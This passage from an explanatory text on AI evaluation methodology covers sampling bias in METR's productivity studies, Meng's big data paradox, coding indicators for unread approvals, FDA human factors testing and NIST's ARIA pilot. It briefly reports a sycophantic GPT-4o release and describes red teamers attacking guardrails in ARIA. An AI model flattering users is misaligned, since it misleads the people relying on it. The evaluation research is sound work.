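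The missing developers and tasks are the ones for which people expected AI to help most, so METR's estimates of the time saved are probably too low. METR calls them a likely lower bound. This reasoning depends on the developers' expectations being at least roughly right, which the first experiment gave good reason to doubt. A re-analysis of the later data offers some support for the reasoning. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated that AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks where developers had predicted a saving of at least an hour and 5% on the rest. This is only suggestive, since TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after some experimentation and did not estimate the uncertainty.

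TFD also includes a rough estimate of the full result. If half the tasks and developers were missing, and they resembled the most favourable cases in the data, the overall time saving would be about 20%. TFD says this estimate cannot truly correct the bias. The 20% figure is not an upper limit either. A task that takes two hours instead of 20 takes 90% less time, far outside the range of effects that TFD estimated.

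The first experiment may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended tasks that were hard to describe in advance. The 19% slowdown may therefore also be overstated, though we can't tell by how much from one participant's account.

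In February 2026, METR listed several ways to change the design. It could run shorter, more intensive experiments and pay developers more. It could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to join. It could also give every developer the same task.

METR tried the last of these in a pilot that November. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

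METR's pilot did not require anyone to give up AI or let anyone choose the task, so it avoids the two main causes of bias in the earlier experiment. But to do this, METR compared one model with another, so the pilot cannot show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. The result also comes from a single task, which may suit the newer model unusually well.

### How a million logs can be worth four

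A researcher with a million logs may feel safe from the problems of a 57-person experiment. In 2018, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published an identity that shows why this confidence can be misplaced. Suppose the researcher wants to know how often something happens across all of an agent's sessions but has records of only some. The difference between the average in the records and the true average is

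error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of sessions recorded, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across all sessions, and ρ is the correlation between being recorded and the outcome. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any set of records. ρ will be very close to zero if the researcher draws sessions at random, but it may not be if users decide which sessions to share.

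In a hypothetical case, 10% of sessions contain a serious mistake, the researcher has 1% of the sessions, and ρ is 0.05. For a yes-or-no outcome, σ is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3. The middle term is √(0.99/0.01), or about 9.95. Multiplying 0.05 by 9.95 and 0.3 gives an error of about 0.15, or 15 percentage points, so the researcher would report a rate of nearly 25% instead of 10%.

When few sessions are recorded, even a correlation of 0.05 between containing a mistake and being recorded can substantially bias the measured mistake rate. Suppose 100,000 out of a million sessions contain a mistake, a true rate of 10%, and 10,000 sessions are recorded. For the measured rate to be 25%, about 2,500 of the recorded sessions must contain a mistake and 7,500 must not. Sessions with a mistake are then three times as likely to be recorded as the others, which could easily happen if people mostly share a session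 when it has annoyed them.

Meng also used the identity to work out an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would typically have the same error. It is roughly f/((1 − f) × ρ²), which here is 0.01/(0.99 × 0.0025), or about four. The number of logs does not appear in the formula, so a million logs from an agent with 100 million sessions would still have an effective sample size of about four.

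More logs can make the result more misleading, because the usual margin of error shrinks while the bias stays the same. With 10,000 logs, the researcher would confidently report a rate between 24% and 26%. Meng calls this the big data paradox. Recording a larger fraction of sessions reduces the error. With half of all sessions recorded and the same correlation, the error would be 1.5 percentage points and the effective sample size about 400.

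Nobody can calculate ρ from the logs alone, because it depends on the sessions that are not in them. Evaluators can therefore use the identity to judge how little bias would ruin an estimate, but not to correct the estimate. The correlation also changes with what is being estimated, so the same logs might give a good estimate of how long sessions last and a very poor one of how often they go wrong.

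### Who is missing from the data

Language is one of the easier gaps to measure. In *Whose Facts Count?*, Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) compared the languages of 600 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M with International Telecommunication Union estimates for internet users. LMSYS-Chat-1M is a public dataset that researchers collected in 2023 from a site where people try out and compare models.

| Language | Sampled conversations | Share of sample | Share of internet users |
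|---|---|---|---|
| English | 458 | 76.3% | 25.9% |
| Chinese | 11 | 1.8% | 19.4% |
| Spanish | 10 | 1.7% | 7.9% |
| Arabic | 1 | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Hindi | 1 | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Indonesian | 1 | 0.2% | 4.3% |

Internet users are an imperfect comparison, because some do not use chatbots and some who speak another language at home write to chatbots in English. But these differences would have to explain a large gap. There was only one conversation in Arabic, and there would have been about 31 if Arabic had appeared in proportion to its share of internet users. A researcher can learn almost nothing from one conversation about how well a model serves people who write in Arabic.

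Benchmarks have gaps of this kind too, and counting the countries they cover can miss them. Zahra and colleagues found 362 questions about the Global South in SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. But 117 of these were about when a Colombian municipality was founded, and the researchers traced them to a single contributor.

Logs from one provider cover only that provider's customers. For example, nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy were for software engineering, but this may be partly because Claude is popular with programmers. If hospitals mostly buy agents from another company, Anthropic's logs would underrepresent medical work. Logs from a second provider would help, but they would still leave out models that people run on their own computers.

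Results also depend on what researchers count, such as tool calls or companies. Suppose ten companies each use an agent. At one, the agent makes 910 tool calls a day, and a person approves every one. At each of the other nine, the agent makes ten calls a day, and nobody approves any of them. A person then approves 91% of all tool calls, but only 10% of the companies have anyone approving them. The first figure is useful for estimating how many unapproved actions occur, and the second is useful to a regulator who wants to know how many companies supervise their agents. Anthropic's estimate that 73% of tool calls had a person involved is a share of calls, but readers could easily mistake it for a share of companies.

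Trial results also depend on how tasks are weighted. Lijo calculated that the same 246 tasks in METR's first experiment support a slowdown of 19% or 24%. The 19% figure averages the proportional change in each task, so a short task counts as much as a long one. The 24% figure is the increase in total hours, which is closer to what an employer pays for.

Systems that people have abandoned tend to disappear from the data. Imagine that 100 clinics buy a chatbot and 60 switch it off within three months because it wastes their time. A survey of users six months later finds that 36 of the remaining 40 are satisfied. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 90% satisfaction, although only 36 of the original 100 clinics were satisfied. Logs have the same flaw, since an agent that a company dropped after a week leaves only a week of records.

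The direction of sampling bias depends on what people have to do to be counted. Usage logs make AI look too good because people who are disappointed with it stop using it and drop out of the data. METR's second experiment required participants to give up AI for half their tasks, so it lost enthusiasts and made AI look less useful than it probably was.

A voluntary survey includes only people who care enough to answer. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them. It recruited them through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, even though it paid around 70% of the participants an average of $200 each. If replying were correlated with the benefit people got from AI at just 0.05, then by Meng's formula the emailed group's answers would be about as informative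 as a random sample of eight people.

People who used AI more also reported larger benefits, so a survey that mainly attracts keen users will probably overstate the average. A better sample would not have solved the survey's other problem, that people are poor judges of the benefit. The median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in the value of their work on two or more questions. It could check the published work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported smaller gains than any other group.

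Incident databases that rely on the press are an extreme case because they include such a tiny fraction of incidents. Suppose newspapers cover one in every 100,000 harmful chatbot replies, and 10% of the people harmed are children. The middle term of Meng's identity is then about 316, so a correlation of only 0.001 between press coverage and the victim being a child would nearly double the apparent share of children, to between 19% and 20%. This would happen if newspapers were about twice as likely to cover a case involving a child, which seems a modest guess. Journalists are right to give such cases more attention, but percentages calculated from their coverage reflect news judgement as well as harm.

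### What a small study is likely to miss

Small field studies can also miss a problem by chance, even when the sample is fair. If a problem affects a proportion p of people and researchers study n of them, chosen at random, the chance that none of them has the problem is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A study of 13 people, like the observations of professional developers using coding agents, has about a 75% chance (1 − 0.9^13) of including someone with a problem that affects one person in ten. For a problem that affects one in 50, the chance is only 23%. To have a 95% chance, researchers would need 29 people for the more common problem and nearly 150 for the rarer one.

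These figures are optimistic because they assume that researchers notice the problem whenever a participant has it. If the problem shows up in only half the sessions with people who have it, the chance of noticing one that affects one in ten people falls from 75% to 49% with 13 participants. Recruitment matters even more, because researchers who recruit people they know may have no chance of meeting someone who tried an agent, hated it and went back to working alone. Recruiting more acquaintances will not help.

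The same arithmetic applies when a study finds no harm. In the AMIE study, no supervising physician had to stop any of the 100 patients' chats, but the true rate could still be above zero. If it were 3%, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no stops in 100 chats, since 0.97^100 is roughly 0.05. Statisticians therefore use the rule of three: after n cases with no events, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, or 3% for 100 patients. A service with 1,000 chats a day could have up to 30 a day that needed stopping and still be consistent with that result.

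Lijo uses the rule in reverse to ask when people can safely stop checking an AI system's work. To establish with 95% confidence that no more than a proportion q of its drafts contain an error, someone has to check about 3/q drafts and find no errors. In one example, checking is worthwhile unless the error rate is below about 0.85%, so someone would have to check 352 drafts without finding an error before stopping. Few organisations are likely to check that many before they start trusting a system, and if they find even one error, they have to check more drafts.

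The rule assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones that will follow. Lijo found no errors in 140 financial briefs written by a small Claude model, which gives an upper limit of about 2.1% on the error rate. But the briefs were based on only 20 sets of company filings, so they partly repeated one another and the real limit should be higher. The 3% limit for AMIE does not apply to the riskier patients whom that study excluded.

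### Correcting for the missing cases

Researchers who know how their sample differs from the population can weight it, so that each member of an under-represented group counts for more. Matching each language's share of internet users would mean counting each of the 11 Chinese conversations in the LMSYS sample about 11 times, and each English one as a third of a conversation.

Weighting cannot, however, add information that the sample lacks. The single Arabic conversation would count as 31, so if it went badly, the weighted results would show every Arabic conversation going badly. By a standard approximation, the 600 conversations, once weighted for language, provide about as much information as 83 drawn in the right proportions. Weighting for language also would not help if the Arabic speaker who found this site in 2023 was very unlike other Arabic speakers.

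Reweighting works only for characteristics that vary within the sample. METR could have given more weight to young developers or to those with large projects, but not to people who refused to work without AI, because none of them took part.

Researchers often do not know the right weights. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (Martinez, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter, using published figures on how often a search engine shows an AI-generated answer. With the same rates for each of three groups of queries, one set of weights gave an overall rate of 39.7% and another gave 70.5%. Weights can also change which of two systems appears better. In Martinez's hypothetical example, system A succeeds on 30% of open-ended questions and 90% of questions that ask for a specific check, while system B succeeds on 50% and 60%. System B is better overall only if more than 60% of the questions are open-ended,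 so a field sample with the wrong mix could make the worse system look better.

It is usually better to avoid the bias in the first place by drawing cases at random from a sampling frame, a list of everything in the population. In the invented case of the agent's mistakes, a random sample of 100 sessions would typically give an estimate that is off by about three percentage points, compared with 15 for the 10,000 logs that users chose to share. A provider has a nearly complete frame for its own product and can draw such a sample at any time.

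Nobody has a list of every AI agent in use, so researchers may do better to sample from a list of places that might use them. A health ministry has a list of hospitals, for example, so it could choose 200 at random and ask each whether it uses a chatbot or has stopped using one. This would find abandoned systems that usage logs miss. However, some hospitals would not reply, and those with something to hide may be the least likely to answer.

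Ethnographers can study only a few places, so they often choose them deliberately, which is called purposive sampling. For a medical system, they might pick one clinic with a poor internet connection, one whose patients speak a minority language, and one that has switched the system off. Choosing this way can be much better than random sampling for finding problems. Suppose a fault affects one clinic in ten overall but half of those with slow connections. Four clinics chosen at random would have a 34% chance of including an affected one, while four chosen from those with slow connections would have a 94% chance. But the researcher has to suspect beforehand that connections matter, and cannot use the result to estimate how common the fault is across all clinics. Finding it in three of the four clinics would be alarming, but the proportion would be high partly because the researcher chose clinics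 with slow connections.

Another approach is to calculate the full range of answers that the missing data would allow. Suppose 60 of 100 clinics reply to a survey and 12 of them report a harmful error. If none of the other 40 had one, the true rate is 12%, and if all of them did, it is 52%. These bounds have the advantage of requiring no assumption about why clinics did not reply, but this also makes them wide when many replies are missing. With a 2% response rate, like the one for METR's emails, they would cover almost every possible answer.

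Lijo applied bounds to a different kind of missing data in METR's first experiment. Each developer did each task once, either with AI or without it, so nobody knows how long the same task would have taken the other way. Without assumptions about how the two times are related, AI could have saved time on between 3% and 82% of the tasks. The average slowdown is therefore consistent with AI saving time on most tasks and causing large delays on the rest, or saving time on almost none.

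Researchers can narrow such ranges by adding assumptions, but they should choose the assumptions before seeing the results. In Martinez's example, if between 20% and 80% of questions are open-ended, system A could be from 20 points better than B to 10 points worse. Someone who sells system A could find a reason to assume that only 20–50% of questions are open-ended, and A would then score higher than B across the whole range.

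Finally, researchers can combine benchmarks, trials, usage data and surveys, as METR recommends, because each misses different cases. METR's work on developers shows why this is useful but difficult. Its second experiment, which probably underestimates the benefit of AI, gave estimates equivalent to working about 1.04 times as fast for new participants and 1.2 times as fast for returning ones. A separate analysis by METR (2026) used logs from seven of its technical staff to estimate how long their work with Claude Code would have taken without it. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these as a rough upper limit on the real gain, since people use AI most for the tasks that suit it.

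The two sets of figures describe different groups, open-source developers in late 2025 and METR's staff in January 2026, so they are not lower and upper bounds on a single number. Both indicate that AI was probably saving time by then, which the second experiment could not establish alone.

Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they all miss the same people. The experiment, the survey and the log analysis all relied on people willing to help with METR's research, and each included people already familiar with AI tools. A developer who tried an agent once in 2024 and never used one again is unlikely to appear in any of them. To learn about such developers, METR would need a source that does not depend on an interest in AI, such as a few questions added to a national labour survey.

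## Turning field observations into indicators that can be checked

Imagine a researcher who spends a week with office staff while they use an AI agent to update customer records. She writes in her notes that people approve actions they have not read. Even if she studied a fair sample of the staff, an auditor who visits a month later cannot confirm or refute this, because the note doesn't specify what counts as reading or how often the problem occurred. To make the finding checkable, she needs an indicator, an observable quantity that serves as a sign of a construct. Getting there takes eight steps:

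1. Name the construct, which here could be "unread approval".
2. Define it, including the borderline cases.
3. Choose observable signs of it.
4. Write a coding guide, the instructions that people follow when they label each case.
5. Have two people label the same cases separately, and measure how well they agree.
6. Check whether the indicator predicts an outcome that matters.
7. Set a threshold at which somebody has to act.
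8. State which system, users and conditions the result applies to.

The order is not strict. If two coders keep disagreeing, for example, the researcher may have to return to the definition.

### A shared standard for measurement

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) adapts a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001 for measuring concepts that people define differently, such as democracy. Under this standard, evaluators describe every measurement as an amount of a concept in instances from a population. In the invented office, the amount is a percentage, the concept is unread approval, the instances are the agent's requests for approval, and the population is every request that staff received in March.

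Evaluators then define each of the four parts exactly, turn the definition into a procedure and carry it out. Mistakes can enter at any of these steps, even when the labelling is perfect. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to know how often its AI search engine stereotypes people in ordinary use. If the company samples sessions in which testers were trying to provoke bad answers, it will greatly overestimate how often this happens. The choice of instance matters too, since a coder who sees only the answer may label it differently from one who also sees the question.

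Writing the definition separately from the procedure lets more people criticise it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, discuss how to measure text that demeans social groups. A definition might list patterns such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. A disabled person could read that list and point out that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational", which would be hard to do if the definition existed only in software.

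Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that the standard does not help evaluators decide what to measure, how to measure it or what to do about the result. A team could therefore follow it and still produce a precise figure that isn't useful.

### Over-reliance in a classroom

In *CIRCLE*, a paper for a 2026 conference, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) try to fill part of this gap by starting with the people the system will affect. Each letter of the name stands for one of six stages, which they illustrate with a hypothetical school chatbot.

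| Stage | What evaluators do | Classroom example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask people in the setting what matters to them | Teachers and school leaders worry that users will defer to the chatbot |
| Identify | Design tasks that make the concern observable | Evaluators plan classroom tasks that involve the chatbot |
| Represent | Run trials with varied participants | Teachers with different seniority and experience of AI take part |
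| Compare | Score what people did and compare it with automated tests | Evaluators count how often teachers review quizzes that the chatbot wrote |
| Learn | Discuss the results with the people they affect | Teachers use the findings to decide what to change |
| Extend | Keep monitoring, and revise the measures | The district watches for growing reliance and changes in learning |

*Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, by Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, develops the second stage in more detail. In one task, students aged 14 to 16 take a grammar and vocabulary quiz through the chatbot, which also grades it. Evaluators keep the answers, the feedback and every message. They then turn each question about the student's behaviour into a statement that a coder can mark yes or no, so they can add up results from many classrooms.

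One of these statements is that the student asked the chatbot whether her answers were correct. This is a poor indicator because a yes could describe a careful student checking an answer she was unsure of or a dependent one who would not trust her own answers. Briggs and colleagues recognise both possibilities when they describe the task, but the yes-or-no mark doesn't record which one applies. They also ask whether the student objects when the chatbot marks a correct answer wrong, which is a better indicator. Evaluators can use the teacher's materials to check that the answer was correct, and a student who objects is clearly using her own judgement. But a good chatbot will rarely make such a mistake, so evaluators may have to introduce some deliberately.

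It also helps to write down how a system is supposed to cause an effect before choosing what to count. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) calls this causal path a linking mechanism. In the paper's example, a rail company uses software to rank job applicants. The scores could influence staff, but so could the order in which applications appear, especially when staff are short of time. An evaluator who had written this down would know to count how many low-ranked applications staff opened, which a test of the scores' accuracy would not measure.

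The school and the rail company are both invented, so these papers show that the procedure is coherent but not that it leads to better decisions than a cheaper one. Schwartz and colleagues concede that the procedure is slower and more expensive than automated testing, and that many teams could not sustain it alone.

### Three indicators of unread approval

In the office example, the researcher might define an approval as unread if the person gave it without reading enough of the request to know what the agent would do. Someone who recognises a routine request from its first line has read enough. Misunderstanding a request after reading every word is a different problem and needs its own name. Automatic approvals, which become more common as users gain experience, also need a separate count because no person gives them.

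The researcher could then choose among three indicators, each of which could mislead in either direction.

| Indicator | Why it could be too high | Why it could be too low |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requests that users approve faster than they could read them | Users may recognise routine requests at a glance | Users may leave a request open while doing something else |
| Share of recorded sessions in which a coder sees an unread approval | Coders may mistake a fast reader for a careless one | Users may take more care when they know about the recording |
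| Share of planted faulty requests that users approve | Users may read a request but lack the knowledge to spot the fault | Users may learn to recognise planted requests |

Approval speed is the easiest indicator to measure because the log already contains it for every request. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a 120-word request takes 30 seconds to read, so approval after two seconds is suspicious, though approval after 15 seconds is ambiguous. Planted requests test supervision more directly, but they are safe only if the software stops the agent from carrying them out.

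Coders need a guide for the recordings. Wallach and colleagues recommend including examples and counterexamples, training the coders and running a pilot to find ambiguities. Here the rule might be to mark a session "yes" if the user approves a long request without scrolling to the end. A counterexample would be a user who had just typed the same instruction herself and so already knew what the request contained.

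### How well do two coders agree?

Suppose two coders watch the same 100 sessions and mark whether each contains an unread approval.

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 sessions, or 80%, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. Each coder says yes in 30% of sessions. If they had handed out their labels at random at that rate, both would say yes in 9% of sessions (0.3 × 0.3) and both would say no in 49% (0.7 × 0.7), for a total of 58%. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, is the share of the possible improvement on chance that the coders achieved:

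kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

With only 100 sessions, the margin of error runs from about 0.3 to 0.7.

Whether 0.52 is good enough depends on what the company will do with the labels. Both coders put the overall rate at 30%, so either coder's labels may be enough for a company that wants only a rough rate. But of the 40 sessions that at least one coder marked as containing an unread approval, both marked only 20. A manager who used one coder's labels to reprimand individual users would be acting on very weak evidence.

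Kappa also depends on how common the behaviour is, so an auditor needs the whole table. If both coders had said yes in five sessions and no in 75, with ten disagreements each way as before, they would still agree 80% of the time, but kappa would fall to about 0.22.

The disagreements are often more useful than the score. If most of the 20 disagreements involve people who skimmed a request, the guide needs a rule about skimming. The coders should then test the revised guide on new sessions, because they will remember what they decided about the old ones.

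### Outcomes and thresholds

Researchers have to compare an indicator with something outside it, which Wallach and colleagues call predictive validity. Agreement between coders isn't enough, because two coders who mark every approval under five seconds as unread will agree perfectly even if the rule is wrong.

The planted requests could serve as this check. Suppose users see 200 faulty requests. They respond suspiciously fast to 60 and approve 45 of those (75%), but take longer over the other 140 and approve only 42 (30%). Speed would then be a useful warning sign. If the two percentages were about equal, the company should drop the speed indicator, however accurately the log records it. The 75% versus 30% gap would not show that making people wait helps, because fast responses may come mainly from overworked staff who would miss the faults anyway.

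A threshold depends on the harm at stake, so data alone cannot set it. The company might tolerate unread approvals for 10% of calendar invitations but not for 10% of payments. The auditor also has to allow for chance. If she finds eight unread approvals in a random sample of 100, the true rate could be from about 4% to 15%, so she cannot certify that it is below 10%. She would need about 700 cases to certify that, if the rate in the sample stayed at 8%.

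### Medical devices: when observed errors decide approval

Medical device makers already have to turn observations of users into evidence that a regulator will accept. In human factors validation, they test whether the intended users can operate the final version of a device without serious mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results for many devices before those devices go on sale.

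In its 2016 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to identify critical tasks, in which a mistake could cause serious harm, and to define success at each before testing. Participants perform all the critical tasks in realistic conditions, which may include dim lighting or several alarms at once. Observers record use errors as well as close calls, in which someone makes a mistake but recovers in time. Researchers who study coding agents often ask participants to think aloud, but these observers may not, because people don't normally use a device that way. Afterwards, an interviewer asks each participant about every error.

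The guidance gives a hypothetical example in which three participants start to flush an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient. In interviews, they say the options on the screen confused them, and two people who made no error report the same confusion. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the mistake when it is tested again.

If serious errors remain, the manufacturer has to show that it cannot practically reduce them further and that the device's benefits outweigh the risk. It cannot rely on a promise to fix the problem in the next version, or on a promise of better training without evidence that the training works. AI developers, who can update a product every week, would find this standard demanding.

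The FDA recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, so a test of a device for nurses and patients should have at least 30. The recommendation relies on a 2003 study by Laura Faulkner, who had 60 people use software and drew 100 samples of each size to see how many of the known problems the people in each sample would have found.

| Participants | Average share of known problems found | Lowest share in any sample |
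|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86% | 55% |
| 10 | 95% | 82% |
| 15 | 97% | 90% |
| 20 | 98% | 95% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

These percentages are reassuring only about fairly common problems. A group of 15 would probably miss a problem that affects one user in 50. The percentages also come from one program, and the "known" problems exclude any that all 60 people missed. The FDA calls 15 a practical minimum and warns that no formula gives the correct number for a particular device.

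It also sets no acceptable error rate. The test is meant to find which part of the design caused each error, and 15 people are too few to establish a rate. For severe harms, investigating each error is often better than setting a numerical threshold. A company that saw one user approve deleting a patient database without reading the request should investigate, whatever the error rate.

The FDA's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026) replaced the 2016 version in August. According to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), the revision mainly updates terminology and leaves expectations for validation testing unchanged.

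Another recent guidance document covers which results manufacturers should send to the regulator. In one of its examples, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects gastrointestinal lesions but leaves the interface unchanged. A presenter explained in the FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026) that the company need submit only a conclusion and a short summary. But a new algorithm could change how far doctors trust the software, even if the screen looks the same. The 2016 guidance describes a similar change in trust, in which a user ignores a genuine overheating warning after repeated false alarms. The regulator may still ask for more, and *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026) advises companies to have their test results ready even if they think they need not submit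 them.

### Why compliance records are not evaluations

Many organisations are required to keep records that look like field evidence. Suppose a bank's policy requires a person to approve every payment an AI agent makes, and its log contains an approval for each of 10,000 payments. The log is good evidence that the bank followed its policy, but it does not show that anyone read the requests.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that evaluators should not use compliance data to compare systems until they have stated the claim they want to make and shown that the data can support it. Their main case is driverless cars. California required companies that tested them to report their mileage and their disengagements, the occasions when the automated system stopped driving or a human took over. A company could achieve a low disengagement rate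 by choosing easy roads as well as by making its cars safer. The reports also left out private roads, simulations and some testing in other states. In federal crash data, several reports may describe the same crash, and a count of crashes is a poor measure of risk without the number of miles driven.

A study of Waymo's cars compared their crashes over 7.14 million miles with a benchmark for human drivers. The comparison depends on whether the human drivers faced similar roads and conditions. The study also needed mileage data from the company, which had an interest in the result. AI providers have a similar interest when they study their own logs. An operator may also decide what counts as an event.

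Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract", a statement of the assumptions that connect the data to the claim. It covers five ways in which the two can fail to match. For the invented office, it might look like this:

| Possible mismatch | What the contract would state |
|---|---|
| Construct | The indicator measures whether people read requests, not whether the agent's actions were safe |
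| Exposure | The rate is a share of all requests that a person approved, excluding automatic approvals |
| Domain | The result covers office staff who updated customer records with one version of the agent in March |
| Capture | The log recorded every request, and coders watched a random sample of sessions |
| Governance | The company ran the software, and an outside auditor chose the sample and checked the labels |

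This statement lets a reader see that the result would not apply to payments, or to a new version of the agent that asks for approval less often. The company also has to plan for the measurement before launch, because if the software never recorded when each request appeared on the screen, nobody can work out later how long users took to approve it.

The proposal is sensible but untested, and Lin and colleagues describe it as conceptual. A company could complete all five rows honestly and still have poor evidence. The contract would make that weakness easier to see, provided someone outside the company can check the entries.

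### What a number leaves out

Ethnographers have good reason to distrust this procedure. The researcher in the office may have noticed that unread approvals happened mostly on Friday afternoons, when a manager wanted the backlog cleared. A company that sees only the 8% rate would miss this, and may order more training when it should have talked to the manager.

The best way to preserve context is to keep the field notes with the rate, so that anyone who questions it can read what happened in particular cases. The FDA's interviews serve a similar purpose. Test designers can also preserve some of the context. Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, asked experts in financial services to describe how their organisations use AI, including who the users are and what could go wrong. A language model expanded these descriptions into 107 test scenarios,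 and people reviewed its drafts at three points. This method preserves what the experts thought to mention, which may not include an unofficial workaround or the pressure on a Friday afternoon. Some context will always be lost, so a company that wants to know why its rate has risen will have to send someone to watch again.

Gaming is a harder problem. A company could eliminate suspiciously fast approvals by disabling the approve button for 30 seconds, but users would look at their phones while they waited. It could also split each long request into six short ones that take only a few seconds to read. This would improve the indicator, but the extra interruptions might make people more careless.

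Indicators can also cause harm when nobody is cheating. Wallach and colleagues warn that if developers use a measure of demeaning text to suppress such text, they may also block replies to people who want help writing about their own experience of prejudice.

The usual defence is to combine indicators that are hard to improve together with a single trick. A delay on the approval button would reduce fast approvals, but it wouldn't help anyone notice a planted fault. If fast approvals fell to zero while users still approved about 44% of the faulty requests, as they did in the earlier example, an auditor would know that supervision had not improved. She should choose the faults herself and replace them regularly, because staff will otherwise learn what to look for. This makes gaming harder, but a company can still train its staff to spot the kinds of fault that auditors prefer.

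Fixed indicators also miss new problems. If the agent began to describe risky actions in reassuring language, users might read the descriptions in full and still approve the actions, and the rate of unread approvals would not change. Evaluators therefore need a permanent way to record observations that fit no existing category. The FDA similarly requires observers in each test to be ready to record errors that nobody anticipated. Schwartz and colleagues include "exploratory signals" in their monitoring stage for the same reason, though they give few details.

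In the office, an observer could spend time each month with five randomly chosen users, without a checklist. Over a year she would see 60 people, which gives her a 95% chance of meeting at least one who has a problem that affects one user in 20. Staff could also report anything odd in their own words. Somebody must have the time and authority to act on these observations and reports. OpenAI, for example, launched the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' unease.

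If a company adds or redefines an indicator, the new figures may not be comparable with the old ones. California has changed its reporting rules for driverless cars, so someone comparing figures from before and after the change could mistake a new definition for a change in safety. A company can reduce this problem by tracking both the old and new indicators for a few months to see how much of any change comes from the definition.

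## One set of applications tested at three levels: NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST has tried to turn people's experience of real applications into scores through its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which began in spring 2024. In the pilot, each application went through a scripted test, an attack by people trying to make it fail, and a session with people using it for ordinary purposes. Readers can therefore see whether the scripted test and the user sessions lead to the same conclusion about an application.

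### Three scenarios and three kinds of test

Five organisations submitted seven applications, which NIST tested in three scenarios (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). Each scenario was a harmless substitute for a more serious risk (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024, *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*).

| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands in for |
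|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing what happens after a chosen episode | Easier access to dangerous information, such as details of biological materials |
| Meal Planner | Suggest meals that fit a person's diet, allergies and tastes | Worse performance for some groups of people |
| Pathfinder | Plan a trip using true information | False statements made with confidence |

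The three kinds of test, which NIST calls levels, worked as follows:

- In model testing, an engineer typically ran a short script to check that the application worked as claimed. The script had three prompts for television, five for travel and eight for meals.
- In red teaming, people tried to break the application's guardrails, the rules about what it may share and what it must withhold. They might try to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu, for example.
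- In field testing, people chose their own series, meal or trip and chatted until they felt they had the information they needed.

Substitutes make the tests safe and easy to repeat, but their construct validity is doubtful. A developer may train a model extensively to refuse questions about biological weapons but never train it to withhold the ending of a sitcom. An application that reveals plots could still withhold dangerous information reliably, or the reverse.

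### From conversations to a risk score

Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations from the pilot by answering set questions, such as whether a reply contained out-of-date information. Red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 10 and combined them into the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. A higher score means more risk, despite the index's name. The pilot version covered only validity and reliability, roughly whether an application did what it was supposed to do and did so consistently.

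The index takes the form of a measurement tree, in which each score summarises the scores below it. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, give the rules for combining them:

1. Summarise the answers to each question across conversations.
2. Combine the questions into one score for annotators and another for testers. Model testing has only an annotator score, because no users took part.
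3. Average the annotator and tester scores to get a score for the level.
4. Take the highest of the three levels as the overall score.

The first two steps use the mean, except that field testing also uses the median. In the published figures for Application A, the annotators' field score of 3.06 is the mean of seven question scores (their median is 2.81), while the field testers' score of 1.67 is the median of five.

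NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications.

| | Application A, travel | Application B, television | Application C, meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

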